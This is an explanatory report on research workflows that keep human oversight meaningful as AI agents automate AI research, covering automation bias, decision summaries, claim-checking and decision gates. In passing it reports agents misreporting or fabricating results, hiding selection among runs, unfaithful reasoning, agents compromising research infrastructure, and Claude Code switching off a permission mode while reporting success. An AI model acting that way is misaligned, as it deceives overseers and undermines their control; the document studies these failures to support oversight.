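# Research workflows that keep human judgment substantive as AI automates research

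## What automated AI research leaves to people, and what makes their judgment substantive

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of developing AI, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments, analyzing results, and drafting papers. Most of these systems are agents, programs built around a language model that take many steps in a row (editing files, starting a training run, reading its output) without waiting for a person at each one. In the early 2020s, researchers at AI companies did nearly all of this work themselves. In 2026, agents at the leading laboratories write most of the code and run a growing share of the experiments, and the people who used to do that work now mainly direct and approve it.

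A person can approve work without understanding it, and the approval record looks the same either way. In industries that automated earlier, especially aviation, people who supervise a machine tend to lose the ability to catch the machine's mistakes. Research organizations now face a similar problem, and several workflow designs are meant to keep supervising researchers informed and competent. Hardly anyone has tested these designs on AI research teams, so most of the evidence comes from aviation, medicine, auditing and ordinary software work.

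### One project, from question to paper

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes the project briefly but is fairly clear about which parts people did.

People chose the research question, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because humans may someday be the weaker party. People also wrote the scoring rubric, which was arguably the bigger decision, since the agents spent the whole project trying to raise the score. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method closes, (P − F)/(C − F), where P is the method's performance, F is the weak supervisor's performance on its own, and C is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

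The agents then took over and designed every experiment. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel, and started again from what they had learned. In 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, they recovered 97% of the gap. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, the agents would have scored 79.4 and the humans 64.6.

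People then had to decide how much to trust the 97% figure. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which no one could have told from that figure.

Other projects leave people more to do in the middle than Anthropic's project, where nobody picked among the branches of the work. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, sorts systems into five levels, from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where AI carries out research from end to end. It places even today's integrated pipelines at L2, "human-verified, AI-executed". At that level the AI edits code, runs analyses and coordinates several steps, while people set the agenda, decide whether a branch should continue, inspect the outputs and judge whether a result is reliable enough to use.

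*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides research into eight stages, from idea generation to publicity, and describes one system that wrote complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. At the later stages, AI drafts the text, draws the figures, simulates reviewers' criticism and prepares replies to the real reviewers, while a person decides which claims to stand behind. That decision is hard because the faults collected in the survey are easy to miss: code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm, fluent manuscripts with unsupported claims, and replies to reviewers that promise revisions nobody makes. The survey stops at June 2026 and models have improved since, but better drafting alone does not solve the main problem it identifies, that AI produces plausible research faster than it can show the research to be correct.

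According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), people at the company still choose the research goals, decide which ideas and findings deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. These decisions are few but major, and the person making them may have done none of the work in between.

### How much the laboratories delegate

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A broader index covers research and development as a whole and weights tasks by human working time. On that index, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, according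 to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision.

The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence about its judgment. Anthropic tested judgment separately, on real sessions in which researchers and Claude had worked on open-ended problems such as a training run that kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had chosen the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

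Anthropic chose the moments behind the 64% figure because the human's choice had room for improvement, so the figure tracks progress from model to model, not how often Claude's judgment is better than a researcher's. On 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, according to a footnote.

A rough calculation combines the two results. Suppose every decision is of one kind or the other, the 20% holds for the best model too, and a share d of a researcher's decisions are detours. Claude then has the better step in 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d) of cases, which is more than half only when d exceeds about 0.68. Researchers presumably take detours less often than that, though Anthropic's samples cannot be used to determine how often they do.

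OpenAI's figures concern delegated tasks. By mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

In November the company followed up with OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents finish a task without intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), that rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. The rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing inference and serving code,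 which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes agents as failing the other 75%, which seems too harsh, since that share would include tasks that succeeded once a person helped. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so some of the rise could reflect better delegation.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights. The Rundown AI quotes one researcher who had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

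The more detailed evidence on how closely people check AI output comes from scientists outside the laboratories. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 accounts by researchers who write code, most of them at American universities. Over half described running the generated code, but few mentioned automated tests or a second person's review. The researchers' confidence in their own checking was unrelated to the checks they reported, but it was associated with confidence in the tool and in themselves. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT and found that they asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise. This is somewhat reassuring, though a follow-up question is only weak evidence of careful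 checking.

### Information, skill, time and authority

Human judgment is substantive when the person deciding has enough information, skill, time and authority that they could have decided differently for good reason. A researcher who approves a sound proposal has judged it substantively only if she would have noticed and refused had it been unsound.

Suppose a researcher is the thread owner for a study of training data, which means she must be able to explain the work and answer for it. An agent proposes a new filter for the web pages that will go into the next large model, because the filter raised a benchmark score from 61.0 to 63.5 in small test runs. She approves it. But the filter favors pages that contain the benchmark's own questions, so the test models had already seen some of the answers and the gain is illusory. This is a good reason to refuse the filter, and she can miss it in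 four ways.

She may lack the information. The agent's summary gives the two scores but omits the overlap between the data and the test, so nothing she was shown could have changed her mind, however expert she is.

Or the summary does mention the overlap, 9% of the benchmark's questions, and she reads the figure but lacks the skill to connect it with the score. She has not built an evaluation herself for a year and a half.

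Even if she could make the connection, she may not have time to check. That would take an hour with the data, this is her nineteenth request of the afternoon, and four agents are idle until she answers.

The last requirement is authority. She has looked, found the contamination and wants to refuse. But the large run started that morning on the assumption that she would agree, and her team's targets count every refusal as a delay, so if she approves, she is only recording a decision someone else made.

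In every version, the log contains the same line, with her name and the word "approved". Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A summary long enough to mention the overlap takes longer to read, and she may read the nineteenth long summary of an afternoon less carefully than she would have read a short one.

The European Union's AI Act already expects overseers to be able to interpret a system's outputs, intervene and override. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that governance frameworks offer little on whether a person could realistically do so at each decision point.

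### The irony of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* examined the automation of industrial processes. Its central irony, as Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, is that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and grasp of the situation decay. The machine handles the ordinary cases, so the operator must handle the rare, difficult ones without the practice that the ordinary cases would have provided.

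Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, arguing that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

The argument begins with the user's two roles: getting something done with the agent and, supposedly, supervising it. The agent generates plans, tool calls and output faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission until the user approves without looking. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, contributes to this. So does anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer seen before forming one's own.

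Deskilling develops more slowly than automation bias. It is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. Making reviewers stop and check might counter automation bias, because they still have the skill to find errors, but it won't help deskilled reviewers, who can't recognize them. Newcomers are probably worst off, since they may never build the knowledge that checking requires.

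Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents by whether users approve. A tired overseer approves whatever reads fluently. If those approvals count as success, training can favor output that is confident, smooth and easy to skim, which encourages the next overseer to skim. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval is not a reliable sign of correctness.

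Almost none of this evidence comes from AI research teams. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws on evidence from older automation, chatbot users, and people writing essays with a language model. The closest match it cites is work by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers supervising coding agents. Those developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. The feedback loop is a hypothesis about what training could do, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it "potential".

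The evidence from inside AI laboratories is only anecdotal, but it is consistent with this. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code for about five months. Another said of the days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." At OpenAI, researchers take fewer of their technical problems to other people, and one team has stopped holding troubleshooting sessions. This removes a bottleneck, as the company reports, but it also gives researchers fewer chances to watch someone diagnose a failure.

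### Objections

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize while a plan unfolds. This distinction seems right, but their other support is weaker. They cite people's own reports of failing attention, as well as EEG recordings that showed reduced brain connectivity when people wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that a skilled professional permanently loses a skill. Direct studies of skill loss are more relevant to that question than anything in their reply.

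Better tools can help, and several of the proposals for keeping human judgment substantive are tools. But clearer explanations and richer logs won't solve the whole problem, as some critics might expect. Explanations can be wrong, they can anchor the reader, and people rarely read them closely. Reading them well also requires abilities that heavy use of agents erodes. And no interface can lighten a reviewer's workload or make a manager welcome refusals.

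Mitchell and colleagues argue against relying on well-aligned systems to make oversight unnecessary, because that would take advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. They add that if alignment depends on human ratings, worn-out raters will corrupt it. This last point applies less to training methods that use AI feedback instead of human ratings, although Mitchell and colleagues regard that shift as a further loss of human correction.

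They also concede a practical difficulty, which is that users may dislike the very systems that reduce their overreliance.

Anthropic's next-step test suggests an objection missing from their list. Research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as Anthropic itself suggests. If so, a human veto will at some point make the research worse on average, however well informed the human is. This may well happen for choices such as which experiment to run next, but the objection has less bearing on decisions about acceptable risk. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A model's skill at choosing experiments does not settle whether to take such steps, and the people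 who decide need to understand what the experiments were.

### Six designs

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty mechanisms for supporting overseers and doubt that any one is enough on its own. Six designs, several of which overlap with their list, particularly suit research teams. Each protects some of the four conditions but not others.

- AI-written rationales and decision summaries protect information: the agent records why it made a research decision, what alternatives it rejected and what evidence it used.
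- Decision gates protect time and authority, because the pipeline stops until a person decides whether and how it continues.
- Comprehension checks also protect information, at the point where it most easily gets lost, by testing whether the person signing off has understood the work.
- Regular unaided practice protects skill by having researchers do a sample of research tasks without AI help.
- Independent human reproduction, in which people obtain a sample of the reported results again for themselves, protects information by giving the team a source other than the AI's own account.
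- Rotating ownership passes each research thread to a new owner at intervals, which spreads the information over several people and strengthens authority, since a newcomer who approved none of the earlier steps has less to lose by rejecting them.

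## AI-written rationales and decision summaries

A thread owner cannot judge a decision without knowing what the agent did, but the agent's full log is usually too long to read. Rationales and decision summaries are meant to provide a shorter account. A rationale gives the agent's reasons, and a decision summary lists the rejected options and the evidence.

### From log to summary

Logging is the first step, because a summary cannot recover what the software failed to record. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, an auditing tool that records the agent's standing instructions, everything in the model's context before each step, every tool call, and all changes to the agent's memory and files. The agent cannot see the logger. The context record is especially useful to a thread owner, who can look up what the agent had in its context when it made a decision instead of guessing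 from the result.

Someone or something then has to pick out the parts that matter. The obvious method is to give a language model the whole log and ask for a summary. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, compared this with a process in five steps:

1. Software sorts the log into steps and separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
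2. A model splits the agent's goal into small requirements.
3. For each step, a model proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled and what evidence it had, with a pointer to the log entry.
4. Fixed rules discard proposals whose pointers fail and flag mismatches, such as a requirement that the agent treated as settled without evidence.
5. A model writes the narrative from what remains.

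Human annotators built reference reports by hand from 32 logs. Under strict scoring that counted any discrepancy as an error, the five-step reports recovered 82% of the reference entries, while reports that the same model wrote in one step recovered 6%. The annotators judged 46% of the one-step narratives unfaithful to the log, but 73% reasonably complete. An AI judge that could compare the narratives with the five-step reports caught 10 of 12 unfaithful one-step narratives. It was far too lenient on overall quality, approving 83% of the one-step narratives that people also rated, while the people approved 22%.

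The agents in this study answered questions using web search and other tools, and a small Gemini model wrote the summaries. A stronger model would probably do better in one step. But research logs can be much longer than the logs in this study, and readers have no reason to go back to the log if the summary seems complete.

### A worked decision summary

In the earlier example, the thread owner's agent wants to filter the web pages for the next large model. A usable summary of that decision might look like this, with all figures and file names invented.

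| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use filter B for the next large training run. |
| Rejected: keep the current filter | It scored 61.0 on the benchmark, against 63.5 for B. Each figure is the mean of three small runs. |
| Rejected: use filter A | It scored 62.1 and costs the same as B. |
| Rejected: retest B without the pages that contain benchmark questions | This would take six hours and delay the large run by a day. |
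| Evidence | Scores: `eval_summary.json`, runs 41–49. Overlap: `overlap.csv`. The pages that B keeps contain 9% of the benchmark's questions. |
| Not examined | B's score on the other 91% of the questions. Any second benchmark. |
| What would reverse the decision | A gain of less than 0.5 points on questions that do not appear in the training pages. |

A reader who knows evaluations can find the problem quickly. The overlapping questions could account for the whole 2.5-point gain if accuracy on them rose by about 28 points (2.5/0.09), which is plausible when a model has already seen the answers. The agent decided against the one test that would settle the matter to save a day, and she may well think the test is worth a day.

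In a good design, different parts of this record come from different sources. A script can copy the scores from the results files, so that no model retypes them. The agent should write down the rejected options when it makes the choice, because once it has seen the results it can too easily fit its account to them. The row on what the agent did not examine is the hardest to fill, since a log has no entry for a check that was never run. A team could compare the log with a list of the checks it normally expects, such as tests for contamination, and enter the missing ones automatically.

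### Linking claims to records

The file names in the table guard against unsupported numbers. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5 mini that reported the energy use of a small neural network as about 596 picojoules after pruning, which removes some of a network's connections. Its results file gave 1,191.4 picojoules for the pruned network, the same as for the unpruned one. The agent had halved the figure in its report, assuming that pruning half the network would halve its energy use.

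One remedy is to make agents leave named files at every stage. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper on machine learning theory, ideally with no more than ten human interventions. Each run must produce a literature review, a research plan, a file dividing the work between theory and experiment, an assessment of the results, and a file recording the decision on follow-up work. Stricter settings can add a file that traces claims to their support. The system's internal reviewer cannot score a draft above 4 if its main takeaways lack pointers to evidence, even if the draft is well written.

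These files let a thread owner see where a project changed course without reading the conversation between the agents. Abdelmoneum and colleagues say the system guarantees only that the files exist and have a valid form, and that the claims in them may be wrong. They have not yet evaluated whether the system reduces human work without lowering quality.

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter control over numbers. As experiments run, the system records every measured value in a registry, including each condition's mean, standard deviation and individual run results. The writing agent can read the registry but cannot change it. Software then extracts each number from the draft and looks for it in the registry under the relevant condition. The system rejects the paper if it finds an unmatched number in the abstract, results or experiments section. It replaces unmatched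 numbers elsewhere with a visible placeholder.

To test the registry's contribution, Liu and colleagues removed verification and ran the system on ten topics without human help, keeping the best of three attempts at each. The number of papers that scored high enough for acceptance rose from 3 to 5, but a manual audit found that 3 of those 5 contained values that appeared in no measurement record. Those 3 should have failed, which leaves 2 acceptable papers, compared with 3 when verification was on. Ten topics are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the test shows that papers with invented results can get high automatic quality scores.

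A number can appear in the records and still be misreported. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numbers from 18 agent-written submissions by hand and found 53 that lacked proper support. Of these, 47 were real values reported as the wrong quantity, such as a standard deviation given as a mean, or one run's result given as an average. In one case, a timing of 1.57 seconds was reported as a 1.57 multiplier for the overhead of quantum gates. The other 6 did not appear in the files. A check that only looked for each value somewhere in the agent's files accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers.

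AutoResearchClaw's registry is better than that because it searches within the relevant condition. But it stores the mean, standard deviation and individual runs together, so swapping one for another might still pass.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around each number. If C is the set of words near the number in the paper and E is the set attached to a matching entry in the results, the score is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|). The checker certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of up to ten slightly different values, a comparison that guards against coincidental matches. It certified an entropy of 0.8749 because an entry labeled as entropy held 0.87487 and scored 0.38. It did not certify a reported result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, because the highest-scoring entry was a configuration setting that scored 0.11.

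The checker was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only 23% of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also sound, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a number but not evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognized nearly all the sound numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. In a test on previously unused claims, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were sound. A team could accept the claims that both methods accept and have people review the rest.

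In 2025, the benchmark MLR-Bench found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of inspected cases. The newer analysis, which used a different benchmark, is less bleak. It suggests that agents lose track of real results more often than they invent them, and that the best agents lose track much less often. The checker certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra, compared with 8–17% for seven of the other eight agents.

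### When the stated reason is not the real one

A verified link shows that a result exists, but not that it drove the agent's choice. A summary can match the log perfectly and still give the wrong reason, because the log contains the agent's words and actions, not what caused them. A summary is faithful if it gives the real reason.

Most measurements of faithfulness concern the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Researchers usually put a hint in the question and check whether a model that used the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

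That figure is a poor guide to research decisions in late 2026. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but later studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, as it often does when choosing between experiments. However, the same review cites evidence that a model may keep writing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer, so the length and care of a rationale are not signs that it is faithful.

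Newer, more practical evaluations test whether someone reading a model's chain of thought can detect what they need to know about its behavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* introduced 13 such evaluations in 24 environments and found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. OpenAI now reports these results when it releases reasoning models, and it tries not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought. This is encouraging for catching misconduct, but it provides less evidence about whether an agent rejected an experiment for the reason it gave.

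A reader can also misjudge honest-looking reasoning without seeing the instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models source texts that conflicted with what they had learned in training and asked them to stick to the sources. In 65.1% of its reasoning traces, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it, while 81.3% of DeepSeek-V3's traces were faithful to the task. These models are old now, and the percentages may not hold for newer ones. Claude's reasoning would have looked responsible to anyone who did not know what the user had asked for, which is a good reason to put the original instruction at the top of a decision summary.

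For a thread owner, the most useful test of an explanation is whether it predicts what the model would do if circumstances changed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that finds odd behavior in a model, edits the prompt and samples new responses. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

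Explanations that pass this test are hard to get. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another AI predict the effects of such edits. Models trained on these experiments became better at predicting their own behavior, even in new settings, but training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. Hint tests can badly overstate progress. One earlier training method produced a gain of 35 percentage points in a hint setting but only 2 on more general questions.

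A research team could use the same method. In the filter example, the team could tell the agent that the retest would cause no delay, then sample its decision 30 times. If the agent still skipped the retest, delay was probably not its reason. A complete investigation of this kind cost about $1–2 on ordinary prompts, but it would cost more with an agent's long working context.

Few researchers seem to check so carefully. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) analyzed 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and found that roughly 21.7% relied on it as an explanation in ways that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. *VERITAS* (2026), which presents a system for testing hypotheses on images, avoids the problem by basing every conclusion on plans, code and outputs that a person can rerun. The thread owner can then check the conclusion, but still has to rely on the agent's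 explanation of why it chose that experiment over another.

### When the summary leaves out what matters

A faithful rationale can also omit a fact that would have changed the reader's mind. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* scores separately whether the reasoning is faithful and whether it lists every factor needed to solve the task. It found that models could appear faithful and still leave out key factors.

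AI-written research summaries often omit how many things the agent tried. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 case study by Owen in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their logs showed that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that the task's rules didn't allow. Every submitted score could still have passed a check against a registry of measured values.

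When asked to compare ways of testing statistical models on small samples, AutoResearchClaw reported that all eight methods had zero bias. The registry accepted the zeros because they were real measurements, but the experiment had failed and could not distinguish the methods. In another run, a person asked whether the methods gave different outcomes, and the resulting paper reported real differences.

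A fixed template helps with common omissions. It can require the agent to report the number of runs, the rule for choosing among them and the checks it skipped. No template covers a problem that nobody anticipated, so the reader also needs enough skill to notice, for example, that eight identical zeros are suspicious.

### When the summary is too persuasive

Even an accurate and complete summary can do harm if it makes people agree too readily. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that explanations alone do not reduce overreliance on AI and can increase it by making the system seem more trustworthy. Confident or humanlike wording also increases reliance.

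More recent evidence is more favorable to explanations, at least for some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with different kinds of AI support.

| Support | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
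| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with an AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

AI-written explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's correct answers and better at avoiding its wrong ones. The accuracy figures imply that the AI was right on about 60% of the questions, so people who saw its explanations did better than the AI alone, and people who saw only its answers did worse.

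The result probably depends on the task, because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, whereas the evidence for a research decision is spread over files the reader may never open. Even with the best support, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

The benefit would also shrink as the AI improved. If the 89.2% and 47.5% held at any level of AI accuracy p, people's accuracy would be 0.892p + 0.475(1 − p). This falls below p once the AI is right more than about 81% of the time, because people would then reject more correct answers than they corrected wrong ones. The threshold should not be taken literally, since the real rates would change with the AI and a research decision seldom has a single correct answer. But the calculation suggests that a summary should direct the reader's attention to weak points, as the rows on missing checks and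 reversal conditions do, instead of arguing for the decision throughout. Some teams may also want the thread owner to record her own view before she sees the AI's.

### Training models to write checkable explanations

Another approach is to train models to write explanations that are easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) learns to write solutions that a weaker model (the verifier) can reliably assess. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) used small verifiers partly as stand-ins for people, on the theory that a solution a weak model can check will also be clearer to a human reader. Training a model to be both correct and checkable sacrificed some performance, a drawback called the "legibility tax."

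*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) partly supersedes that result. It divides the work between a solver, which is trained only to be correct, and a translator, which turns the solver's solution into a form the verifier can check. The paper proves that the game's equilibria correspond exactly to translators that are faithful and checkable, and no legibility tax appeared in its experiments.

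The same division would suit research agents, with one model choosing experiments and another writing the summaries, but a training signal would be harder to get. Mathematical problems have known answers, so the verifier's mistakes are clear. When a team chooses between two experiments, the right choice may take months to emerge, and the team may never run the experiment it rejected. Until someone finds a substitute for known answers, this kind of training seems better suited to the parts of a summary that have known answers, such as whether the cited file supports the stated number.

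### Fixed goals and open exploration

A template is easiest to design when the team knows in advance what a good result would be. A 2026 research agenda called human-guided agentic research argues that for much important work, especially in AI safety, teams don't know this. It distinguishes research toward a fixed destination, such as a higher benchmark score, from research with only a direction, such as finding out why a result looks odd.

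When research has a fixed goal, the reader can mostly check whether the output meets it. Open-ended exploration has no such test, so the reader has to judge how the agents reached their result. Agents may pursue dozens of branches at once, and an unnoticed error early in one branch can invalidate everything that depends on it. Someone must also keep comparing branches to decide which to abandon. The reader therefore needs both a summary of the final result and a record of which branches the agents opened, dropped, or never considered.

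The agenda calls for accurate, verifiable records that people can use to guide agents at a human pace, interfaces that present those records clearly, and concepts and habits for reasoning about what the agents do. It also calls for user studies, since a tool that makes researchers faster may not make them better informed. Its author describes asking the coding agent Claude Code to find ways of subverting an automatic permission mode. The agent reported success. Several turns later, the author searched the history and found that the agent had simply switched the mode off, a detail that had been hard to notice in the long output.

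Commenters on the proposal objected that such tools soon become obsolete. They argued that frameworks built around the failings of one generation of models tend not to outlast it, and that people may not need special interfaces at all if agents acquire good research taste and report faithfully. The author had already addressed the point about taste in the proposal, arguing that nobody would leave even an excellent human researcher unsupervised for months, because the work might drift from its goals. One commenter replied that departing from the goal is sometimes the point of research.

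The objection is strong against tools that correct specific errors. On the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analyzed, the official judge found no mismatches between code and paper in GPT-6 Astra's submissions, while six weaker agents failed 56–84% of those checks. A team using the best models may soon have little need for a registry that catches stray numbers. The case for decision summaries is more durable, because a better agent will produce more work and a person still won't be able to read all of it.

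### The cost in reading time

Checking everything by hand is already impractical. The automatic checker found numbers to check in 99 submissions, with an average of 147 in each. It certified 76% of the numbers for GPT-6 Astra and 14% for Claude Opus 5.5. In a paper with 147 numbers, a person would have to check 35 at the first rate and 126 at the second. If each took a minute, that would be about half an hour of work at the first rate and more than two hours at the second.

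A decision summary is quicker to read because it contains only the numbers the decision depends on. The filter summary takes about a minute. Suppose the thread owner receives nineteen like it in an afternoon and needs ten minutes to open and understand the evidence behind each. With these figures, which are also invented, reading the summaries would take about twenty minutes and checking them all would take more than three hours. She will have to choose which ones to check, and that choice is easier when each summary lists its gaps.

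On their own, summaries can preserve the information behind a decision, including rejected options that nobody would otherwise remember six months later. That information can remain available after the thread owner leaves, as long as the files the summaries point to still exist. While she is there, she still needs an afternoon to check the summaries and enough experience to see that 9% of the questions might explain the whole gain.

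## Decision gates at fixed and triggered points

A decision summary can give a thread owner a good reason to refuse, but her refusal only matters if it comes before the work starts. In the filter example, the large training run had started that morning, so she could object but it was too late to decide whether to run it. A decision gate prevents this by blocking the pipeline until a person chooses what happens next, unlike a notification, which she can read while the agents carry on.

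Fixed gates stop every run at the same points, such as before an experiment starts or before a paper goes out. Triggered gates stop a run only under certain conditions, such as when code fails or the system rates its own confidence as low. The evidence on both comes mostly from academic teams automating research in economics, machine learning and physics. The case for committing to a plan early comes from psychology journals. No leading AI laboratory seems to have published a controlled test of its own gates.

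### What a gate receives and what the person can do

AutoResearchClaw's *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide* describes what a researcher sees and can do at a gate. When the pipeline pauses after generating hypotheses, it shows her a note on why the stage matters, a preview of the files produced and an automatic novelty score. She can open the full output, then approve it, edit it, discuss it with the AI, add guidance for later stages, skip the stage, return to an earlier one or abort the run.

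Most of these actions amount to approving, revising, redirecting or stopping. A reviewer needs to be able to redirect when the work is competent but not worth continuing, though designers may be tempted to leave this option out. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) describes a project in which the first attempt strictly avoided external software packages. The researcher sent the agent back to choose a more empirically significant idea and allowed a package for reading real observational data. The researcher would have had no good way to ask for this if the only options had been "approve" and "reject".

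Redirecting the research also has to be easy, because a reviewer will hesitate to object if it means throwing away a week of work. *MatHarness* (2026) describes a materials science system in which a human intervention changes the stored state the agents work from, so they can continue without restarting. The system also records the intervention, so later readers can see which conclusions depended on it.

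An approval should apply to one version of the work. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) presents BLAZE, a research system with checkpoints for the topic, the idea, the experiment, submission, and ethics and authorship. The record of each decision includes who made it, when, the reasons and the scope. It also includes a hash of the approved file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. If an agent alters a plan after approval, the plan's new hash won't match the recorded one.

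Decision gates don't guarantee that the person exercises judgment. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) criticizes research systems that offer a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the person verifies, what information they see or how anyone tracks their accuracy. Such a step can make an unvalidated result look human-verified.

*Grounded autonomous research* (2026) discloses more than most papers about what its pauses involved. During the main run of its physics pipeline, people typed nine interventions. Four supplied papers from behind paywalls, four restarted the system after crashes or other interruptions, and one reported on the state of the computing. None concerned scientific direction, parameters or interpretation, so the number of pauses is a poor measure of human oversight. The researchers had added some general checking rules during a pilot, and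 the run may not have needed more than that.

### Committing before the results are visible

At a gate before an experiment, the thread owner can judge the plan only on its merits because she doesn't know the result yet. Once she does, she may be less critical of a method that produced a result she wanted.

If the pipeline had stopped before the small runs that tested filter B, she could have set a rule to adopt the filter only if it gained at least 0.5 points on questions that do not appear in the training pages. The 2.5-point gain on the whole benchmark would not have satisfied that rule. The six-hour retest would have been part of the plan, so nobody would have had to defend it as a delay.

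Scientific journals already have a procedure of this kind, the registered report. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals have adopted it. Reviewers assess the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before the authors collect data. If they approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval, though the authors can add exploratory analyses.

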